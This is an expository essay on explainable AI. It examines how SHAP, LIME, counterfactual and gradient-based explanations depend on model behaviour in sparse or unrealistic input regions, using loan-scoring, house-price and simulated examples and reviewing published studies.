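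Zhu and colleagues then removed the 30% of inputs with the highest epistemic uncertainty and repeated the comparison. With the nearest-neighbour estimate, the correlation rose on eight datasets and stayed the same on two. With a random-forest estimate, it rose on four and fell on five. So inputs in sparse regions were obscuring a relationship between instability and class overlap that held elsewhere, at least when uncertainty was estimated from distance to the training examples. This is some reason to think sparse regions differ from class boundaries, but it doesn't show that explanations are less robust in sparse regions.

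Zhu and colleagues rely on two individual cases for sparse data itself. In data on types of glass, the most uncertain test sample was an outlier when they plotted it on the two features that SHAP ranked highest. Among handwritten digits, they took the most uncertain image and found the nearest training image with a different label, which they judged meaningless as a counterfactual explanation. They did not test whether the explanation misdescribed the model in either case. They argue that explanations have little relevance where the model has little data, an objection that also applied to the applicant on £400,000.

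### Are the explanations wrong about the model?

Mikriukov and colleagues claim that explanations of uncertain predictions are unfaithful, meaning that they misdescribe the model. They base this mainly on a test that replaced the top one to five features in SHAP's ranking with typical values from the training data. If SHAP has found the features that matter, the model's output should change a lot. The output changed substantially for inputs with low uncertainty but very little for inputs with high uncertainty.

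The three models provide a check on this reasoning. At $x=2$, replacing $x$ with the typical value 0.5 lowers the output by 1.5 in model A, 0.5 in model B and 2.4 in model C. B's output changes least because B is flatter. This makes B's explanation look the least faithful on this test, even though the models have only one feature and no attribution could have picked the wrong one.

Their choice of scale adds to the problem. They measured changes in log odds to avoid missing changes in predictions that are already close to certain. If a prediction falls from 99% to 50%, its log odds fall by 4.6. If a prediction falls from 55% to 45%, the model's answer changes, but the log odds fall by only 0.4. The researchers squared these changes, so the first counts more than a hundred times as much as the second. Uncertain predictions start near 50% more often, so they would tend to score low even with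 perfect explanations. A better test would compare the effect of replacing the features SHAP ranks highest with the effect of replacing randomly chosen features of the same input. If the random replacements changed the output just as much, the ranking would be wrong.

In another test, they added columns of pure noise to the data, retrained the models and measured how much of each attribution went to real features. Noise received a larger share in explanations of uncertain predictions. SHAP may have been wrong about the model, or the model's output may really have depended on the noise for those inputs, in which case SHAP was right and the model was at fault. This test can't distinguish the two because both would produce the same attributions.

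### Images unlike the training images

Explanations of images seem to get worse when the images differ from those the model learned from. In *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*, Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025) studied methods that explain an image by picking out its most influential regions. They started with CUB, a collection of bird photographs, then explained images from three other sources: a different collection of North American birds, photographs of things other than animals, and CUB photographs with added noise and distortions.

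They scored explanations in two ways. Insertion reveals the regions of an image in order of importance and averages the probability the model gives to the class as they appear, so a high score is good. Deletion removes regions in the same order, so a low score is good. These are the scores for one existing method:

| Images | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
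| CUB birds | 0.725 | 0.027 |
| Other North American birds | 0.523 | 0.017 |
| Distorted CUB birds | 0.368 | 0.018 |
| Things other than animals | 0.311 | 0.026 |

The explanations got much worse on the insertion score but slightly better on the deletion score, where lower is better. These results are compatible because both scores average the model's predicted probability. If the model gives a familiar bird a probability of 0.9 and an unfamiliar one 0.5, both scores will tend to be lower for the unfamiliar bird, even if the explanation picks the right regions in both. Some of the fall in insertion may therefore reflect lower confidence rather than worse explanations. Comparing each score with the probability for the whole image would help show how much.

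Gupta and colleagues' own method takes the model's uncertainty into account when it chooses regions. It raised insertion scores to 0.737 on the CUB birds and 0.556 on the other North American birds. Most of the gap remained, and some of it may be impossible to close. If a model can only answer with a species of bird, a photograph of a sweet pepper contains no correct region to highlight. An explanation can at most show which parts of the pepper produced the wrong answer.

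Such failures aren't always visible. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) compared different networks' attribution maps for small pictures of clothing. One network had been trained on those pictures, and the others had been trained on something else. The maps from a network trained on ordinary photographs looked similar to those from the clothing network, but the way they ranked the pixels showed no similarity.

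Sparse data can also make an explanation misdescribe the model when the explanation method itself learns from data. Some methods learn a dictionary of patterns from a network's internal activity and use it to describe what the network does with a new input. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) trained a small network and such a dictionary on the same inputs, then gradually rotated and rescaled the distribution of new inputs. The dictionary described the network less accurately as the inputs moved further, while a version that adapted to the new inputs stayed almost perfectly accurate. The network was the same throughout, so the errors came from the dictionary. A plain gradient would not have this weakness, because computing it doesn't require learning a dictionary from data.

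### Removing training data on purpose

All these experiments compare inputs that differ in more than the amount of nearby training data. Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, came closer to isolating the effect of that amount. They simulated 20,000 people in two groups, with an outcome that depended on two measurements in the same way for both groups. They then removed from the training data everyone in one group whose first measurement fell below a threshold. They left the test data complete, so the model had to make predictions for a kind of person absent from its training data.

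They explained each prediction with LIME and recorded how often the surrogate gave the same answer as the model. This tests the explanation's accuracy directly, because it compares the explanation with the model rather than with the true outcome. They then calculated the difference in agreement rates between the two groups. For a neural network without group membership as an input, the difference rose from 0.18 percentage points with complete data to 0.84 points when the remaining training data covered only 20% of the range. For a network with group membership as an input, it rose from 0.18 to 4.46 points.

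Group membership matters here for the same reason that employment status mattered for the self-employed applicant. Without group membership as an input, the network treats both groups alike, so the other group's records still cover part of the missing range. Once it is added, the network has to extrapolate to a combination of group and measurement for which it has no records. Adding it also raised the difference for logistic regression from 0.08 to 2.2 points.

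This is the best evidence that sparse data can make explanations less accurate, and it gives step 3 of the argument some of the support it lacked. The effect is still modest, since LIME's agreement with the model differed by less than five points between the groups even with 80% of one group's range missing. Averaging over the whole group may, however, hide larger errors for people in the missing range. The smallest differences also deserve little weight, because they varied between experiments whose conditions should have been identical. With complete data and equal groups, the network that used group membership had a difference of 0.18 points in this experiment and 1.1 in a separate one.

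That separate experiment varied the size of the group without removing any part of its range. When Mhasawade and colleagues cut the group from half of the training data to a twentieth, the difference for the network without group membership stayed at 0.19 points. On real census data, with men as the smaller group and income as the outcome, the same cut raised the difference for logistic regression from 1.40 to 3.77 points in one version of the model and from 1.13 to 2.11 in another. In the simulation, a twentieth of the training data was still about 700 people spread over the whole range, which was apparently enough for a problem with two measurements. The census data have about a dozen variables, so a small group leaves many more combinations of values with hardly anyone in them.

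## How explanations of ordinary inputs depend on unrealistic ones

Explaining an ordinary applicant, and not just one earning £400,000, can involve unusual inputs. Suppose a student earns £16,000 and owes £1,000, like hundreds of past borrowers. To explain her score, a Shapley-value method combines her income with debts from other people's records, including those of high earners who owed £40,000. It therefore runs the model on an invented applicant who earns £16,000 and owes £40,000. The model's score for this applicant affects the student's explanation, even though nobody in the bank's records resembles him.

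Premise 2 can therefore hold for typical inputs as well as rare ones. Freiesleben and König object to explanation methods running a model on made-up inputs only when those inputs fall where the model has no training data and equally accurate models can disagree.

### Two features that are always equal

Suppose two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are equal in every record, with values spread evenly from 0 to 1. A bank might have such data if it copied each applicant's income from two documents that always matched. The models $2x_1$, $2x_2$ and $x_1+x_2$ give the same output for every real input, so testing on real data can't distinguish them.

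An analyst wants to explain the input (0.8, 0.8), for which all three models output 1.6. The average output is 1, so the analyst has a difference of 0.6 to divide between the features. Marginal Shapley values use the interventional definition, so when only $x_1$ is known, the method keeps $x_1=0.8$ and takes $x_2$ from a randomly chosen record. A record of (0.1, 0.1) produces the artificial input (0.8, 0.1), which never occurs in the data. The three models output 1.6, 0.2 and 0.9 for this input.

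Averaging over all the records gives these expected outputs:

| | $2x_1$ | $2x_2$ | $x_1+x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature known | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only $x_1$ known | 1.6 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Only $x_2$ known | 1 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Both known | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| **Attribution to $x_1$** | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| **Attribution to $x_2$** | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

With two features, the attribution to $x_1$ is

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\bigr],$$

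so for $x_1+x_2$ it is half of $1.3-1$ plus half of $1.6-1.3$, or 0.3. The models agree when neither feature is known and when both are, because those calculations use only real inputs. They disagree when one feature is known, and there the method relies on inputs like (0.8, 0.1).

All three attributions are correct about their models, but the data determine only the total of 0.6. The split can even be absurd. The model $11x_1-9x_2$ also matches the other three on every real input, but its attributions are 3.3 and −2.7. Its output for (0.8, 0.1) is 7.9, although no real input gives more than 2. A model's explanations of real inputs can therefore mislead if the model behaves differently on artificial ones.

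With more features, the method relies more heavily on such combinations. Ten features can be known or unknown in 1,024 ways, and in 1,022 of them the method mixes values from different people. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes a variant that draws each unknown feature separately, so even the filled-in values may not fit together. The analysts in that study rated this variant the clearest.

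Mixing can produce unrealistic combinations when features are related, like the student's income and debt. If the features are independent, mixing is harmless because the combinations are as realistic as the records themselves.

### The inputs that other methods make up

The other methods divide the credit between the equal features in much the same way. In the table, the nearest input is the one with the smallest total change in the two features.

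| Explanation of (0.8, 0.8) | $2x_1$ | $2x_2$ | $x_1+x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME coefficients | 2 and 0 | 0 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| ICE curve for $x_1$ from 0 to 1 | rises from 0 to 2 | stays at 1.6 | rises from 0.8 to 1.8 |
| Nearest input with an output of 1.8 | (0.9, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.9) | several, including (0.9, 0.9) |
| Integrated gradients from (0.5, 0.5) | 0.6 and 0 | 0 and 0.6 | 0.3 and 0.3 |
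| Gradient | 2 and 0 | 0 and 2 | 1 and 1 |

On tabular data, LIME typically draws each feature independently, so its artificial inputs might include (0.9, 0.6). Reducing the width $\sigma$ gives more weight to inputs close to (0.8, 0.8), but their features still aren't equal. LIME also needs these inputs to determine a unique pair of coefficients, because on real inputs alone, any two coefficients that add up to 2 would fit all the models perfectly.

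On text, LIME deletes words at random. *LIME-LLM* (2026) gives the example of "The movie was bad" becoming "movie bad", and argues that a classifier trained on natural sentences gives unreliable predictions for such fragments. A classifier that adds up a weight for each word handles a fragment as well as a sentence, but a network that responds to word order may not. Instead of deleting words at random, *LIME-LLM* has a language model write fluent variations. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a review, lists several variants for other kinds of data that sample from an estimate of the data's distribution, and one that discards anomalous samples.

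**ICE curves.** The curve for $x_1$ at (0.8, 0.8) keeps $x_2$ at 0.8 throughout. If $x_1$ takes the values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, ten of the eleven inputs never occur. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, drew such curves for networks and random forests trained on two strongly correlated features, only one of which affected the outcome. The curves followed the true relationship reasonably well where there were data, but could be very different elsewhere. In some curves, Hooker and Mentch drew the part supported by data as a solid line, which would help a reader. They could do this because they had simulated the data and so knew which feature values occur together, but a bank would have to estimate this.

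**Counterfactual search.** The formula of Wachter and colleagues doesn't favour inputs that resemble real cases. For the model $2x_1$, the nearest input with an output of 1.8 is (0.9, 0.8), at a distance of 0.1. The nearest realistic one is (0.9, 0.9), at a distance of 0.2, so searching for the closest counterfactual leads away from the data.

*P²CE* (Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo, 2026) describes the same problem in an earlier method, which searches a grid of possible changes to each feature while ignoring how the features are related. That method might recommend that a young applicant have the investments of a much older one. The *P²CE* method uses an outlier detector to reject unrealistic candidates, then keeps searching, because a larger change can lead back to realistic values. Here it would reject (0.9, 0.8) and could go on to (0.9, 0.9). Filtering out unrealistic results only after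 an ordinary search could miss (0.9, 0.9), because the search might already have dropped it for being further away.

Integrated gradients follows a straight path from a baseline to the input, and this path may cross regions without data. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse, 2026) examines a network that classifies people for Parkinson's disease using brain scans and genetic variants. A person has zero, one or two copies of each variant. The network converts each count into a list of numbers, and a point halfway between two of these lists corresponds to no genotype. Most combinations of whole counts are also missing from any study, because just 20 variants allow about 3.5 billion combinations. The researchers report that the network's gradients were large and variable in these regions without data.

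They replaced the straight path with a route that passes through the genotypes of real participants. In their tests, this gave attributions that were more faithful to the network than those from ordinary integrated gradients. The route still crosses unobserved points between one participant and the next. It also needs participants who are genetically closer to the person than the baseline is. Without them it becomes nearly straight again, so the method works least well where data are sparse. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) describes other ways of keeping the path near the training data, including one that uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to generate realistic examples.

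An attribution can be poorly supported even when its path is realistic. In the equal-features example, the straight path from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.8) passes only through inputs whose features are equal, as in the data. The models' attributions still differ because integrated gradients use the slope for each feature separately.

**Plain gradients.** A gradient needs no distant inputs, but each of its components gives the effect of changing one feature while the others stay fixed. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ always change together, the data determine only the effect of changing both. Any smooth model that outputs $2x$ whenever both features equal $x$ must satisfy

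$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}+\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_2}=2$$

at those points, but the two slopes could be 2 and 0, or 11 and −9. If the features were nearly equal instead of identical, the data could settle the split, but only through the small differences between them.

A gradient stays close to the input it explains, but it still depends on extrapolation if the data never vary in the direction it measures. This is an exception to Hooker and Mentch's claim that gradients and LIME avoid extrapolation because they use the model's behaviour close to the data.

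*Explaining any black box model using real data* (Björklund, Henelius and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two-feature data that lie in two narrow bands, one with $x_2$ near −1 and the other with $x_2$ near 1. Two classifiers separate the classes equally well within the bands but behave differently outside them. For some inputs, the gradient makes $x_2$ appear more important than $x_1$, although $x_2$ hardly varies within a band. The inputs for which this happens depend on the classifier. The paper's own method, SLISE, avoids artificial inputs by fitting its surrogate only to real examples, but on the equal-features data, only its preference for simple surrogates would determine which split it gives.

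### How models behave on artificial inputs

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods that alter inputs assume the model behaves well outside the data. Hooker and Mentch tested this assumption on permutation importance, a global method with the same fault. To measure a feature's importance, an analyst shuffles its values among the records and checks how much the model's error grows. If the feature is pregnancy, the shuffled records list men as pregnant as often as women.

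They simulated data with ten features between 0 and 1, and an outcome that was a weighted sum of them plus a little noise. The first five features had a weight of 1, and the others had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. They trained linear models, random forests and neural networks on 2,000 records at a time. When the features were independent, every kind of model ranked them correctly. When the first two had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked those two above the other three features with the same weight, and often above the feature with a weight of 1.2.

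Larger samples removed the distortion when correlation was weak, and raising the number of records from 100 to 5,000 reduced it when correlation was strong. This is to be expected if sparse data caused the distortion, since a larger sample includes more of the unusual combinations.

A simpler simulation shows how a forest goes wrong. The outcome depended only on $x_1$, but $x_2$ was strongly correlated with it, so few records had a high $x_1$ and a low $x_2$. To predict for such inputs, each tree has to use a cell that stretches to the nearest records. Some trees use records in which both features are high, and others use records in which both are low. With an even split, the forest's output at (0.9, 0.1) is about 0.5 instead of the correct 0.9. Lowering $x_2$ from 0.9 to 0.1 therefore changes the output, so $x_2$ appears to matter. A marginal Shapley calculation for the ordinary input (0.9,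 0.9) would also use (0.9, 0.1), and would give $x_2$ credit for the same reason. That credit would describe the forest correctly, but it would come from combinations of features that hardly ever occur.

When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 neural networks on data of this kind, the networks disagreed with each other much more at points far from the data than at points near it. The linear models kept the right order throughout. With 2,000 records, they could estimate each weight to within about 0.02 despite the correlation, and because the true relationship was linear, those weights also applied where there were no records.

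The journal version, *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021), states the general conclusion in its title, but the size of the effect depends on the model. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) repeated the ten-feature test. The two correlated features were again overrated in the random forests, but in the neural networks their importance stayed close to its value without the correlation. These networks predicted as accurately as the linear models, so they may have learned a function that was nearly linear everywhere.

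Hooker and Mentch also used real data on hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature seemed to be one of the more important features when they shuffled it without retraining the model, but quite unimportant when they shuffled it and then trained a new model. This is weaker evidence of extrapolation, because a new model can compensate for losing temperature by using other features that carry the same information.

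### A house worth minus a million dollars

Borgonovo and colleagues also examined SHAP, a local method, on real data from 506 districts of Boston, each with 13 features and a typical house price. They compared a linear regression that included interactions between pairs of features, a neural network and a random forest. The regression predicted held-out prices best, explaining about 92% of their variation, compared with 85% and 80% for the other two models.

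For one district, the price was \$8,800 and the regression predicted \$6,000. SHAP attributed \$448,000 to the property-tax rate. Attributions add up to the prediction minus the average output, and the average was about \$22,500, so the other twelve features must have totalled roughly −\$464,000. Borgonovo and colleagues found that the regression predicted a price of minus a million dollars for one of the artificial inputs used to compute the explanation.

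Access to motorways also received extreme attributions in these data, as low as about −\$400,000. It is strongly correlated with the tax rate, so the huge opposing attributions resemble the 3.3 and −2.7 of the model $11x_1-9x_2$. Interactions would make this worse, because the product of two features can be very large for combinations the regression was never fitted to. Testing on the held-out districts did not reveal the problem, because their features were combined in the usual ways.

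Borgonovo and colleagues report that extrapolation had little effect overall on the explanations of the network and the forest, although shuffling still inflated the network's importance score for motorway access about fourfold. A forest can't produce figures as extreme as the regression's, because its outputs are averages of prices in the training data. No attribution can therefore exceed the gap between the cheapest and the most expensive district. But an attribution within that limit can still be misleading, as it was when Hooker and Mentch's forest responded to an irrelevant feature, and it would be harder to notice than a price of minus a million dollars.

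### Counterfactuals cut off from the training data

*The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) examined whether counterfactual explanations have any connection to the data. A classifier may assign a class to an isolated pocket of inputs that contains no training example of that class. If a counterfactual falls in such a pocket, the explanation depends on an accident of training. The paper gives the example of a doctor who receives an explanation that isn't based on any existing medical case.

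They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example of the same class without the model's answer changing along the way. To test for this, they found the nearest correctly classified training example from the other class to each test input. They sampled many points within that distance of the input and kept those that the model assigned to the other class. They then checked whether a chain of closely spaced points, all assigned to that class, linked each kept point to a training example, and widened the search when no chain did.

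The table shows the share of test inputs with at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby, and the average share of nearby counterfactuals that were unjustified. The half-moons data are artificial and have two features, and the recidivism data concern whether defendants reoffend.

| Data and model | Test inputs at risk | Average share unjustified |
|---|---|---|
| Half-moons, random forest | 37% | 7.0% |
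| Boston housing, random forest | 63% | 16.0% |
| Boston housing, support vector machine | 29% | 6.1% |
| Recidivism, random forest | 81% | 26.6% |

Both models of the Boston data used the same features, so the difference between them comes from the kind of model. Laugel and colleagues also suggest that inputs far from the class boundary are more likely to get unreliable explanations, because the search for a counterfactual covers a wider area. If so, typical members of a class could be at greater risk than borderline ones.

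These figures describe what a search could find. The results were less alarming when Laugel and colleagues ran three published search methods on inputs for which at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. Of the counterfactuals the methods returned, 2% to 6% were unjustified on the recidivism data, 0% to 16% on the Boston data, and 17% to 33% on the half-moons data. The worst results, 30% to 37%, rest on few cases because they came from a textbook set of 150 iris flowers. The method that looks for the closest counterfactual did worst or joint worst on every dataset. The other two accept a somewhat larger change in return for higher confidence or fewer altered features, which may have helped them avoid small pockets.

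The definition also counts some unrealistic counterfactuals as justified. A logistic regression never has unjustified counterfactuals, because a single flat boundary divides its inputs and any two points on the same side can be connected without crossing it. Similarly, (0.9, 0.8) is a justified counterfactual for the model $2x_1$, because a path connects it to the real input (0.95, 0.95) along which the output stays at 1.8 or more. Yet no record has $x_1=0.9$ and $x_2=0.8$, and changing $x_1$ alone would have no effect on the equally accurate model $2x_2$. The test used by Laugel and colleagues detects only isolated pockets, so its percentages leave out unrealistic counterfactuals like this one.

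## Whether behaviour outside the data belongs in an explanation

The regression on Boston house prices predicted minus a million dollars for one of SHAP's artificial inputs, so a defender of SHAP can argue that the \$448,000 it attributed to the property-tax rate described the model accurately. If a local explanation has to describe the model, and the model behaves strangely on unrealistic inputs, then an explanation that ignores those inputs is incomplete. Someone who argues this accepts premise 2, that explanation methods draw on outputs from sparse regions, but denies that this makes the explanations unreliable.

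### The causal argument for marginal values

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend marginal Shapley values with an argument from the theory of causation:

1. The inputs to a program cause its output, whatever the causal relations between the things those inputs describe.
2. To measure the effect of a cause, one sets it to a value and leaves the other causes alone.
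3. So when a method sets some features to an applicant's values, the remaining features should keep their usual distribution and not adjust to the ones it has set.

In symbols, if the method sets the features in $S$, the expected output is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

where $do$ marks a value that someone sets instead of merely observing, and $X_{\bar S}$ stands for the other features, drawn from the records as they come. This is the marginal calculation that produced the artificial input (0.8, 0.1). The bank's software works in the way the argument assumes: typing a larger debt into one field doesn't change the income in the next, although people with large debts tend to have large incomes.

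Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP so that the unknown features depend on the known ones, and used the marginal calculation as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal calculation is the correct one, and that researchers make SHAP worse when they try to bring it closer to its original definition.

Their experiments add little to the argument. In one, they repeatedly picked four measurements from smartphone-sensor data, fitted a linear model that predicted one from the other three, and compared Shapley values with the correct attributions, which they defined as each feature's weight times its distance from its average. Marginal values came closer, but for a linear model that definition is the formula for the marginal Shapley value, so the comparison was circular. The loan experiment by Chen and colleagues was circular in the same way.

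The causal argument shows that marginal values describe how the program responds to its inputs, but not that anyone needs to know the effect of a change that never occurs in the data. A user who wants to know something else can accept all three steps of the argument and still have no use for the result.

### Conditional Shapley values

Conditional Shapley values follow the observational definition, which keeps the links between features:

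$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

In the example with two features that are always equal, knowing that $x_1=0.8$ means that $x_2=0.8$ too. The model therefore runs only on (0.8, 0.8), and the expected output is 1.6. The same is true when only $x_2$ is known. With neither known, the expected output is still the average of 1. So

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1.6-1)+\tfrac12(1.6-1.6)=0.3,$$

and $\phi_2$ is also 0.3. The calculation never used the model's formula, only its outputs on real inputs, so $2x_1$, $2x_2$ and $x_1+x_2$ all receive (0.3, 0.3). Even $11x_1-9x_2$ does.

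Conditional values remove the dependence on arbitrary behaviour outside the data. However, they give half the credit to $x_2$, even though the model $2x_1$ doesn't use it. An analyst therefore can't tell from these values which of the two features the model uses. Janzing and colleagues use nearly the same example as their main evidence against conditional values.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, accept this consequence. The data manifold is the small part of the input space that realistic inputs occupy, here the line on which $x_1=x_2$. Any model can be written in many algebraic forms that agree everywhere on the manifold, and they argue that the choice between these forms can be misleading. In their view, an explanation should measure how much the model depends on the information in a feature, and two equal features carry the same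 information. They add that mixing features from different records is a poor way to study the formula, because a complex model can behave in almost any way on the mixtures.

To show that marginal values can be wrong, Frye and colleagues simulated 10,000 points with 20 features. In an ordinary point, all 20 features were close to 0 or all were close to 1. In the 1% that were outliers, the first five features were close to one of these values and the rest were close to the other. A forest model designed to detect outliers identified them all. The researchers counted an explanation of an outlier as correct if the first five features received the five largest attributions. Marginal values failed this test for about a quarter of outliers when the features had little noise and for two thirds when they had the most. Conditional values failed far less often.

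The marginal calculation failed because it created outliers of its own. If it combines the seventh feature of a point near 0 with the other features of a record near 1, the seventh no longer matches the rest, and the forest may flag the mixture as an outlier. The credit that the seventh feature then receives describes the forest fairly and is wrong only as an explanation of why this point is unusual among the data. Frye and colleagues judged the explanations by how well they explained that, which is reasonable for an outlier detector. They also knew the conditional distribution exactly because they had simulated the data, an advantage that a bank wouldn't have when calculating conditional values.

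### Estimating what usually goes together

With real data, someone has to estimate which values of the unknown features accompany the known ones. The bank can do this for the student who earns £16,000 by looking at the debts of hundreds of borrowers with similar incomes, but it has no such borrowers to look at for the applicant who earns £400,000.

Chen and colleagues handle this by assuming that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, so the expected value of one feature changes linearly with another. Suppose average debt rises by £100 for each extra £1,000 of income. If the average applicant earns £50,000 and owes £4,000, the expected debt of someone on £400,000 is £39,000. The expected score when only income is known is then 342, whereas the marginal calculation, which uses the average debt, gives 412. No record supports the £39,000 figure, so the method still extrapolates,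 but in estimating the applicant's debt rather than in scoring odd combinations of features.

Both definitions also use the final score of 420. Conditional values remove unrealistic artificial inputs, but they don't help when the input being explained is itself in a sparse region.

Frye and colleagues tested two ways of estimating the conditional expectation. One trains a generative network to fill in missing features, and the other trains a network to predict the model's output directly when some features are hidden. On survey data with ten yes-or-no questions about drug use, they could calculate the lowest achievable error, 0.0436. The marginal calculation had an error of 0.0634, the generative network 0.0536 and the direct method 0.0441. The generative network removed about half of the marginal calculation's avoidable error, and the direct method removed nearly all of it.

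These are averages over the whole dataset, which can hide poor estimates for unusual people. *Precision of Individual Shapley Value Explanations* (2023) found that Shapley values were less precise for inputs in the outer regions of the training data, and advises more caution in using them there. Conditional values therefore depend most on the data in regions where there is little of it.

### Comparing an input with its neighbours

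One compromise keeps the marginal calculation but draws the missing values from records close to the explained input. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, call this Neighbourhood SHAP. If $x_{i,\bar S}$ are the values that record $i$ would fill in, the expected output becomes a weighted average:

$$v(S)\approx\frac{\sum_i d_i\,f(x_S,x_{i,\bar S})}{\sum_i d_i},\qquad d_i=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x_{\bar S},x_{i,\bar S})^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

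The weights $d_i$ have the same form as LIME's, except that $D$ measures how far the filled-in values are from the input's own. A very large width $\sigma$ gives ordinary SHAP. As the width shrinks to zero, all the attributions do too, because the input is then compared only with itself.

The equal features show how much this helps. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose records within 0.3 of (0.8, 0.8) on each feature count equally and the rest don't count. The neighbours' values on each feature then run from 0.5 to 1 and average 0.75, and their average output is 1.5.

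| Attributions at (0.8, 0.8) | $2x_1$ | $2x_2$ | $x_1+x_2$ | $11x_1-9x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.6 and 0 | 0 and 0.6 | 0.3 and 0.3 | 3.3 and −2.7 |
| Conditional | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.3 and 0.3 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.1 and 0 | 0 and 0.1 | 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.55 and −0.45 |

The artificial inputs are less extreme, and an unused feature still gets no credit. But the split differs between the models as completely as before, though the numbers are smaller. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes another compromise, which sets features as Janzing and colleagues recommend but counts the model's output only on the manifold. For the two equal features, only (0.8, 0.8) is left, so each again gets 0.3. If two features never differ in the data, a method can separate their effects only by running the model on inputs where they do differ.

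Real features are rarely identical, and Ghalebikesabi and colleagues report some success with Neighbourhood SHAP. They trained classifiers to tell real records from the artificial inputs, and the classifiers could no longer do so reliably when the neighbourhood width was small. They also built a deliberately deceptive model to predict reoffending, which used only race when an input looked real and an unrelated column when it looked artificial. For ten people chosen at random, ordinary SHAP gave some of the credit to the unrelated column, but Neighbourhood SHAP gave it none.

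Neighbourhood SHAP also measures something different from ordinary SHAP. On one hot day in the bicycle-rental data, ordinary SHAP gave temperature a positive attribution, and Neighbourhood SHAP with a small width gave it a negative one. Both can be right if that day's temperature brings more riders than an average temperature would but fewer than a slightly lower one would. The researchers support the negative sign with the correlation between temperature and rentals, which is 0.47 overall and −0.08 among days of similar temperature. But −0.08 is close to zero, so it is better evidence that extra warmth stops increasing rentals than that it reduces them.

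The method works least well in sparse regions. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues acknowledge that a small width makes the attributions vary more when there are few close neighbours. They suggest widening the neighbourhood until the nearest quarter of the records carries no more than three quarters of the weight. For the applicant on £400,000, that would mean comparing her with people who earn £100,000 or less, who are too different from her to count as neighbours. The method also works less well with more features, because distances become less meaningful. In their tests, a small width gave better predictions of the model's nearby outputs than a large one, but the advantage was smaller on datasets with more features.

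### Which part of the model people ask about

Freiesleben and König argue that explanations should not rely on a model's behaviour where it had no data to learn from. They reason that a model is qualified only where it had data, and that most people who ask for an explanation want to know about the model there. They grant that unrealistic inputs reveal more about a model, which is useful for debugging and checking robustness.

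This argument relies heavily on a claim about what most people want, without a count to support it. Chen and colleagues claim instead, also without a count, that being true to the model is best for most applications. Both sides agree that most users want to know about the model, but they disagree about how much of it. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* reviewed 150 business-research papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% drew conclusions about the data instead of the model. That count is relevant, but it covers one academic field, and researchers may not want the same things as loan applicants. The positions are easier to judge for particular purposes.

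### Finding a bug

A developer looking for faults has good reason to run the model on unrealistic inputs, because the model may one day receive them. Suppose the bank with two matching income documents uses the model $11x_1-9x_2$. The developer can see that something is wrong from attributions of 3.3 and −2.7, but not from conditional values of 0.3 and 0.3. If a clerk later mistypes one document and the input becomes (0.8, 0.1), the model will output 7.9. Still, an attribution averages over many artificial inputs, so a developer who suspects this fault would learn more by testing mismatched documents directly.

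Other faults show up in conditional values but not in marginal ones. Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earned over \$50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for responding to sex. The retrained network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people. Yet the marginal importance of sex, averaged over people, fell to zero, while its conditional importance stayed about the same. Zero is correct in that changing the entry for sex no longer changes the output, but the network had presumably learned to use other features that carry the same information. An auditor who relied on marginal values would therefore clear a network that treats men and women almost exactly as before.

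Conditional values can flag a sensitive feature even when it isn't an input, which Chen and colleagues consider an advantage. But they would also attribute part of the prediction to sex if the network used only working hours and men in the data worked longer. An auditor who sees sex flagged therefore has reason to investigate, but still has to find out which features the network uses. An auditor could sensibly compute both kinds of value and look closely where they differ.

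### Advising a rejected applicant

Advice depends on what the applicant can change. If the bank's model is $2x_1$ and she finds an error in the second document, marginal values correctly show that fixing it won't help, whereas conditional values suggest that it will. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend marginal (interventional) values for loan applicants.

But if she gets a better-paid job, both documents change. Raising both features by 0.1 raises the output by 0.2 under all four models, so advice to get a better-paid job doesn't depend on how the model behaves outside the data. It would also hold if the bank retrained its model and $2x_2$ replaced $2x_1$. Advice about her circumstances therefore has to allow for features that change together, as Freiesleben and König's position requires.

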